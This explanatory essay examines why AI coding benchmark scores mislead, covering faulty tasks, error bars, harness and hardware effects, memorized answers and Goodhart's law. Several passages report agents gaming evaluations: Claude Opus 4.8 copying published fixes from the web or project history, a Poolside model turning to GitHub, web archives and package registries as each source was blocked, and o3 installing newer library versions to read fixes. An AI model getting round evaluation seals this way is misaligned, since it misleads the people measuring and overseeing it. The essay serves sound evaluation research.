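- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the hidden test required two.
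- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The best models' score of 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks, is therefore strange. The agents counted 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which raises the minimum to 105. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 109 broken tasks on the agents' count, or about 153 on the engineers' count.

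Low-coverage tests are the only one of the four faults that makes a task easier to pass, but they probably don't explain all of the model's passes on faulty tasks. The agents gave low coverage as the fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers chose it as the most common issue in about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed every one of these, at least 26 passes on the agents' count, or 36 on the engineers' count, were on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. Some of those 36 may also have had weak tests, because the engineers could give a task several labels.

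The rest of the explanation must be that a "broken" task can still be solved. A strict test rejects a solution only if it differs from the original in the detail the test checks, and a model may guess that detail. A programmer who knows a project's conventions would often choose the same function name, and Scale AI's lists of requirements include some of these details. Where a description is misleading, the model may follow the surrounding code instead. It may also have seen the fix in training or found it in the project's history.

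A model may pass a task with weak tests even if its fix is incomplete. It may pass a task with an unfair test by writing a correct fix and making a lucky guess, or because it knew the answer. OpenAI's counts do not show how often each happened.

However, broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise in scores. The best score went from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is about 417 extra passes. Even if the earlier model had failed all 249 tasks that the engineers rejected and the later one had passed them all, 168 of the extra passes would have come from the other 482 tasks, a gain of about 35 percentage points on those tasks. Some of those 482 tasks may be faulty too, because neither group of reviewers looked at the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably worse at catching weak tests than strict ones.

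A flawed benchmark can also change which system ranks first. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. After the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

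### How much of a gap is chance

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how different the score might have been with another draw. For tasks that are marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(S(1 − S)/n)

where n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, this is 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

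The difference between two scores is less certain than either of them, because both contain error. If a second model scores 83%, the standard error of its three-point lead is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The second model's true score could be anywhere from about two points behind the first's to eight points ahead. Even the six-month rise in the best score on SWE-bench Verified, from 74.9% to 80.9%, is only slightly larger than its margin of error of 5.1 points.

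This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks, and that a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing them task by task. Suppose both models solve 390 tasks, the better one solves another 25 that its rival misses, and the rival solves 10 that the better one misses. Only those 35 disagreements help decide which model is better. The standard error of the three-point lead falls to 1.2 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero. If the counts had instead been 50 and 35, the interval for the same lead would have included zero. The task-by-task comparison requires both models' results on every task, which a chart in a launch post does not provide.

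The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are not independent, because nearly half of them come from one project, the web framework Django, and five projects account for over 80%. A model that has learned Django's conventions could improve on a large part of the benchmark at once. Miller's correction for such clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The increase for SWE-bench Verified may be quite different, but the simple formula probably makes its scores look more precise than they are.

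A model's score also changes when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination and setting. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model averaged 23.9%, but a single run could have put it at 21.4% or 26.4%. The scores still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was set to zero. The computers that run the models round numbers and group requests slightly differently each time, and a different word early in a run can then send the model towards a different solution.

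Repeating the runs reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and that no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Reporting the best of several runs makes the problem worse. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the less stable combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best of ten will on average be more than two points above the mean, a gap as large as many of the improvements companies announce.

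OpenAI changed figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and some of the edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models. In comments after the changes, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The changes may not have been improper, but readers could not tell how many runs were behind each figure.

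### Harnesses, providers and machines

Two scores may also come from different test conditions. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain found a larger gap for an older model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with their tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report. Some models they tested failed tasks because the models could not use the harness's tools at all.

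Newer evidence suggests that the usual effect is much smaller. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs without changing anything, which showed how much difference to expect from chance. Earlier comparisons lacked this measure.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun with the same setup. Switching model changed the result on 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, most differences between two harnesses were within five points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. In one case, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but one was 3.4 points behind another in the second. The second run alone would have shown a statistically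 significant harness effect.

There were exceptions. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points, probably because the model's responses sometimes hit a length limit, after which Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

The two sets of findings are consistent if a harness matters most when it takes away something the model needs, such as a usable tool or room to finish an answer. Epoch AI notes that the effect is especially large for weaker models, which are less able to work around an awkward harness. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, deliberately created such a shortage by letting the model see only about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which is very little for a coding task. When the harness shortened old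 tool output to make room and stepped in when work stalled or repeated itself, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43.

Harnesses also differ greatly in token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses on 50 tasks with two models. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but the least efficient harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient.

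An obvious way to make a comparison fair is to run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, did this on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. CAIS's paper, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, also gives results for OpenAI's models in Codex and the developers' self-reported scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
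|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 is 4.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the developers' figures but 6.2 points behind when both run in the same harness. Both gaps are close to the margin of error for 731 tasks, so neither is strong evidence that one model is better. A shared harness may also favor some models over others. OpenAI's models score higher in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for them, by margins ranging from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for the older GPT-5, so a bare command line may suit Anthropic's models better. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A company's own harness is a reasonable choice for the second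 purpose, but the resulting score should not be compared with a rival's score from a generic harness.

A benchmark can also change while its name stays the same. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page reports that an upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved scores significantly, so its main chart now leaves out older results. Developers have also skipped tasks that would not run on their machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. In the worst case, where the model would have failed all 23 missing tasks, a score of 80% on 477 tasks would fall to 76.3%. Epoch AI, which also omits some tasks, thinks the effect on its own scores is tiny.

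Changes to the prompt seem to matter less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that range could be due to chance.

The service that runs the model can cause larger problems, especially for models that anyone can host. Epoch AI found hosting companies that returned empty or cut-off answers, set lower length limits than they advertised, or refused requests when too many arrived at once. If the tester counts these failures as wrong answers, the score falls for reasons unrelated to the model. At one provider, the model never received the instruction on how much to reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch AI found that these faults affect new models more than established ones, which makes first-day comparisons especially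 unreliable.

A model's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line test on which Anthropic later compared Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness and changed only how much computing power and memory each task could use. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

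Extra resources up to about three times the recommended allowance mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Larger allowances let the model succeed with methods it could not otherwise have used. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science tools. Under a strict limit, this uses up the memory before they write any of the solution, but a model that works out the mathematics with basic Python can still pass. Strict limits therefore favour models that use few resources, while loose limits favour models that make use of what is available, and both are reasonable to test. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving models five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the test set-ups are documented and match.

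### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small, turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each move does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, which puzzled the company because the same model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and a few short notes. As the record grew, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

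OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting its start. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The model had not changed, so 13.3% was a poor measure of what it could do.

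François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

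When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
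|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning barely affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but changed it by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, where Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model that thinks privately writes less in its notes, and so loses more when the harness discards its thoughts. The best run with the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

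The right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models is 62.7%, because ARC Prize tested the others in its standard set-up too. The comparison that spread after the launch, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, credits the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness, a mistake TNW admits making in its own coverage. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI's own experiment gives a rough check. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3%, about 60 points below Astra's best score with similar features. The two models played different sets of games, but Sol played the public ones, on which it had scored higher in the standard set-up, so the gap is more likely too small than too large.

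The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do. The features behind it are available to any paying customer, and using them counts as reasonable effort to get the model's best work. They also bring the test closer to what people did, since nobody wiped the human players' memories after each move. OpenAI could therefore fairly put 99.9% at the top of its launch announcement, but it should have stated the harness beside it. ARC Prize keeps the other test as well because it believes a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That standard is defensible, but it is stricter than the one people had to meet.

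Neither score shows that Astra is generally as capable as a person. ARC Prize says it is not claiming this, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now states which of the two harnesses its results use. Results for other companies' models need this information as much as OpenAI's do. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test, but TNW reports that the same model completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Nvidia's harness may not meet Chollet's conditions, and a model that completes every level can still lose points by using too many actions. But 30.2% was clearly not the most Opus 5 could do, and comparing it with Astra's 99.9% repeats the mistake people made with Sol.

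## Answers the model has memorized or looked up

A correct answer can be poor evidence of ability even with a faultless grader and equal conditions, because the model may have already known the solution or found it during the test. In either case the third premise fails, since the model did not use the ability the task was meant to test.

A model that remembers a solution from its training data has benefited from contamination. A solution it finds on the web while working is equally poor evidence of its ability, though this isn't contamination. Using general knowledge, such as how Django sends queries to a database, doesn't weaken the evidence in this way. Any expert would use that knowledge, and it also helps with tasks that nobody has written yet, while a remembered or retrieved solution helps with only one task.

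It is not always easy to tell memorization from learning. A student who works through ten years of past exam papers has probably learned the subject, but if the examiner reuses an old question, her answer may show only that she remembers it. If the examiner changes the numbers, she has to use the method again.

Remembering a library's release notes, which list what changed in each version, is a harder case. Knowing Django's release notes helps a programmer work with Django today. But a SWE-bench task presents the code as it was before a particular change, when nobody could have read notes about that change. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, objects to agents finding information during a test that would not be "available in the realistic setting" the test imitates. The same criterion can be applied to information a model has memorized.

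The hidden tests for one Django task in SWE-bench Verified require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An engineer working on the issue at the time could not have known that Django would add it. GPT-5.2 may have learned about the parameter from the release notes rather than from the benchmark, so removing SWE-bench from the training data might not have removed this advantage.

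### How OpenAI probed for memorized answers

To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI tested three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, it followed the same procedure:

1. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, its description, the original fix and the tests, and had it question one of the three models about the task.
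2. GPT-5 had 15 turns. It could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the other model's answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come back, on a scale from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adapted its approach.
4. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

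The strongest published example is Gemini's. GPT-5 gave it only a task ID, made up of a project name and a number, and Gemini identified the fault and gave the old and new rules for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Programming skill alone could not produce those details from an ID.

In answer to a question from GPT-5, Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The original fix deleted that comment and the code beneath it, so both were in Astropy before the fix. GPT-5's question had also already described the behaviour that the fix removed. The quotation shows that Opus 4.5 had seen Astropy's source code, which it would get during the task anyway, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had seen the solution.

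GPT-5.2 remembered much of the fix for a Django issue, but not all of it. Given part of a sentence from the issue, it supplied the right class and method and the exact condition that the fix added. OpenAI describes this as "the exact gold patch", meaning the original fix. However, GPT-5.2 put the condition too early in the function, before the line that looks for a username stored under another name, so its version would have turned away some legitimate users.

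The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many. A model that recalls nothing in 15 turns may still have seen the task, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted may not use it when working on the task. Testing tasks written after a model's training had ended would show how often the probe gives false alarms, because the model could not have seen those tasks. The results are also a poor basis for ranking the three models, which OpenAI acknowledges probably differ in capability.

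OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete fix word for word, and this was partly why OpenAI recommended Pro.

### How much memory adds to a score

Developers try to remove test material before training. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic deleted documents containing five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. It also broke longer tests into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of them. A third filter searched for canary strings, distinctive text that some benchmark authors insert so developers can find and exclude their work.

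Anthropic found that reworded questions and official solutions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had still got into the training data. It also published a suspicious answer to an AIME question that asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working ended with 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237.

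Anthropic suggests that the model had memorized the answer, which is plausible given what was in the data. But the model may instead have worked it out without writing down the last steps, because its written work was nearly right. It correctly counted 27,904 and then needlessly subtracted one. Without that subtraction, the fraction reduces to 109/128, which gives the answer, 109 + 128 = 237.

Finding test material in the training data also does not show how much that material raised the score. CharXiv Reasoning asks questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. The company rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, so memorization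 probably contributed little to the original scores. The rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect.

For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude-based auditor compare each finished patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorized it. The auditor gave weight to distinctive comments and to identical code where other solutions were possible, but not to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task on which any compared model had an attempt that looked suspicious, and recalculated the scores.

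With a filter strict enough to remove 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original lead was 24.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.1 on Verified, so this is good evidence that copied solutions don't explain most of the gain. Anthropic goes further, concluding that memorization "does not explain" the improvement.

The filter could easily miss a model that remembers one useful fact and writes its own code around it, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, so if OpenAI's engineers were right that 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones on average. Prior exposure probably explains some of these passes.

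### Answers found during the test

Agents can now also search for a known solution. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor gave an auditing model the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's history, which came with the task and still contained later changes. The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the solution in 63% of its successful attempts.

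Cursor then reran the benchmark without the project's history and with almost no internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on retrieval. If 63% of its successes were retrieved, they accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when the sources were closed off. Assuming its other results stayed the same, Opus 4.8 still solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

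Retrieval most distorts comparisons between older and newer models. Cursor also ran tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and Jain gives scores for both conditions.

| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
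| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose 14.8 points in the standard harness and 6.0 in the sealed one. On 300 tasks, a six-point gain is within the margin of error unless someone compares the results task by task. Composer 2.5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 in the standard harness but lower in the sealed one.

Cursor sells its own models and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in casting doubt on public ones. But its model, Composer, lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not consider Composer's standard score there reliable. He also warns that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Models searched for solutions more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

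Earlier tests found far less of this behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, estimated that at least 0.1% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified succeeded through retrieval. The only model they found doing this was OpenAI's o3, on two of 498 tasks. Their figure is a minimum and comes from a different benchmark, so it is not directly comparable with Cursor's 63%. But Cursor's comparison of older and newer Claude models also suggests that older models did this less.

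Jain describes an agent that had to fix an old bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the test machine had a newer version of jq. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the AI company Poolside discovered that a model was looking up answers. Over one weekend, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro and reached about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed a similar jump. The model had been reading solutions in the projects' history. When Poolside removed the history, agents looked on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and package registries, from which programmers download libraries.

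SWE-Bench Pro was therefore less affected by memorization than Verified, but still very vulnerable to models looking up answers. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's and Poolside's findings.

### When looking things up is part of the job

Programmers routinely look things up, and an agent that finds a working fix in two minutes may be more useful than one that spends an hour writing its own. CAISI points out that a programmer facing a new fault cannot copy a solution that hasn't been written yet, but a good deal of maintenance involves faults that someone else has already fixed. If a company runs an old version of an open-source library, a good engineer should find the published fix and apply it. For that work, 87.1% may predict Opus 4.8's usefulness better than 73.0%, though the lower figure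 is the better guide for a new fault in private code.

It is sometimes unclear whether using material found online is cheating. In one Terminal-Bench task on rendering images, Poolside's agent found a small program on the programmer's website that solved a similar problem, and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues conclude that this cannot be "dismissed as cheating outright", because relating a new problem to a solved one is a large part of software engineering.

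Even on a test of web search, an agent can look up the benchmark's solution instead of working out the answer. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and the agent is supposed to piece each answer together from ordinary pages. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detection method found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Eleven of these came from a set-up where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score for that set-up fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

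For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 answers in a multi-agent run. Five were still correct when it reran the questions without the leaks. In single-agent tests, the company marked the flagged answers wrong. This takes less work but is probably too harsh, since the reruns show that a model often could have found the answer properly.

These corrections are far smaller than Cursor's 14 points, probably because every SWE-Bench Pro task taken from a public project has a published solution that is easy to find, while BrowseComp's answers had leaked in only a few places.

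### Keeping the answers out of reach

Testers can make answers harder to look up. Before each task, Cursor replaced the project's history with a single entry and let the agent connect only to package registries. In its runs of SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS also hid the history and blocked five GitHub addresses, but warned that its fixes might not be comprehensive.

Cursor's seal may not be complete either. CAISI had caught o3 using a package registry to install a later version of a library and read the corrected code, so an agent in Cursor's harness might be able to do the same. Sealing is also unsuitable for tasks that need the internet, such as a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to download a video from YouTube. And it doesn't prevent a model from using solutions it remembers from training.

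Poolside told the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, which reduced the behaviour in early tests but did not eliminate it. The instruction also made the rule explicit, so testers could fairly mark down an agent that broke it. Having people or another model review records of the agent's work catches more cases, but a model trained to spot known tricks can miss new ones.

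Canary strings are the easiest protection against memorization, but they work only if every copy of a test carries the string and every developer filters for it. Copies easily lose their markings, as the reworded AIME questions that got past Anthropic's filters show. Anthropic therefore asks people to add the strings to models' published answers too. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting benchmark files.

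Rewriting questions, as Anthropic did with CharXiv, shows whether a model depends on the original wording, but it takes manual work and suits only some tests. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test that draws on textbooks and university exams, in Mythos Preview's training data. It could not rework enough of the questions for a fair check, so it left the result out of the model's card. That was probably the right decision, though it gives readers one less score to compare.

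Private tasks guard against both memorized and looked-up answers. Cursor builds its own benchmark from private code, so agents can use the web as they would in normal work without finding the fix there. Apart from the work of writing the tasks, the main drawbacks are that outsiders cannot audit them the way OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, and that the benchmark's owner is often selling one of the models being tested.

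New tasks avoid this problem for a while. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 21 and 22, after Mythos Preview's training data was collected. The model scored 97.6%, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6, whose public training data ended in May 2025. Neither model could have memorized the solutions, so a gap this large is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better at writing proofs.

However, the contest has only six problems, and proofs are hard to grade. Anthropic used three AI models as judges and took the lowest of their scores. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, though the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 proofs. MathArena, which runs AI models on mathematics competitions, scored Opus 4.6 at 47.0%, so the grading method may explain a few points of the gap but not all of it. The 2026 problems are now public, so a fresh test of models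 trained after March will need new ones.

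## How optimizing a score separates it from capability

A score can become a worse measure of capability when developers use it to decide which changes to keep, even if the grader is fair, the conditions are equal and the model has never seen the answers. At first, most changes that raise the score also improve the model, because the easiest way to solve more tasks is to get better at them. Once developers have made the obvious improvements, more of the remaining gains come from luck, quirks of the test, or skills that only the test rewards.

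In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply rises and falls with spending, but the link may break once the bank starts basing policy on that measure. The version people now call Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace this version to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. This wording overstates the problem, since a measure under pressure may lose only a little of its value, depending on what breaks the link.

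### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are probably better than average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. Likewise, a developer who tests many versions of a model and releases the top scorer has selected partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because no proxy is exact.

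In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range of scores breaks down at the extremes. When the best models solved a third of SWE-bench Verified, a higher score usually meant that a model could fix more bugs. But some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, so even a perfect engineer may score only around 84% without lucky guesses or inside knowledge. Above that level, a rising score increasingly measures how well a model anticipates unstated requirements.

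In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which their scores on two tests no longer match as closely. A coding benchmark could lose its value in the same way. Models that fix GitHub issues well have probably tended to be good at other programming too, because broad training on code helps with both. If a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks in SWE-bench's format, the model's score will rise, but its ability to design a system may not. The model has become better at fixing GitHub issues, and the developer hasn't cheated.

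In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In AI, a company might publish only its most flattering runs, or an agent trained to get high scores might look for the hidden tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many recent cases of such behaviour by agents.

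### The luckiest of a hundred

To illustrate the regressional case, suppose a developer trains 100 variants of a model, all with a true pass rate of 80%, and tests each on the same 500-task benchmark. The standard error is 1.8 points, so most scores fall between 78% and 82%. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 84.5%.

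The developer appears to have gained 4.5 points, which is more than the usual 95% margin of 3.5 points for a single score. That margin assumes that the developer picked the variant before seeing the results. The error from picking the highest-scoring variant afterward grows slowly with the number of variants tried, from about 2.8 points for 10 variants to 6.9 points for 10,000.

In practice, some variants will be better than others. Suppose their true pass rates also have a standard deviation of 1.8 points around 80%. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 variants will score about 86.3% and have a true rate of about 83.2%. Half of the apparent gain is real, because true differences and luck contribute equally to the spread. In general, if both follow a bell curve, the real share of the gain is the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance. Regressional Goodhart on its own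 makes a gain look too large, but it doesn't make the chosen model worse.

The 4.5-point figure is also too high if the variants' errors are correlated, which is likely because they all take the same tasks. Suppose every variant solves 350 of the 500 tasks, none solves another 50, and each has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 100. They still average 80%, but their scores can differ only on those 100 tasks. The standard deviation of their scores falls to one point, and the best of 100 scores about 2.5 points too high. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy tasks, all the variants benefit equally, so this doesn't affect which one wins. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image-recognition models' errors overlap in this way and showed that the overlap lets researchers reuse a test set for longer.

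A second, held-out test removes the remaining bias. If the developer runs the winning variant once on 500 new tasks, its earlier luck doesn't carry over, and it will score 80% on average. This score is still uncertain by 1.8 points, but it's as likely to be too low as too high. If the developer runs all 100 variants on the new tasks and reports the best, the bias returns. *AIRA_2* (2026) therefore uses three sets of data with its research agents, one to guide the search, one hidden from the agents to choose which model to keep, and one to measure the result.

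### When more optimization makes a model worse

A model sometimes gets worse as its score rises, and bad luck in selection can't explain that. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this effect using reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers train chatbots to score well on those predictions, so the reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

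Collecting enough human judgements to track the true reward would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They could then optimize a language model against a proxy and check how the gold model scored it at every stage.

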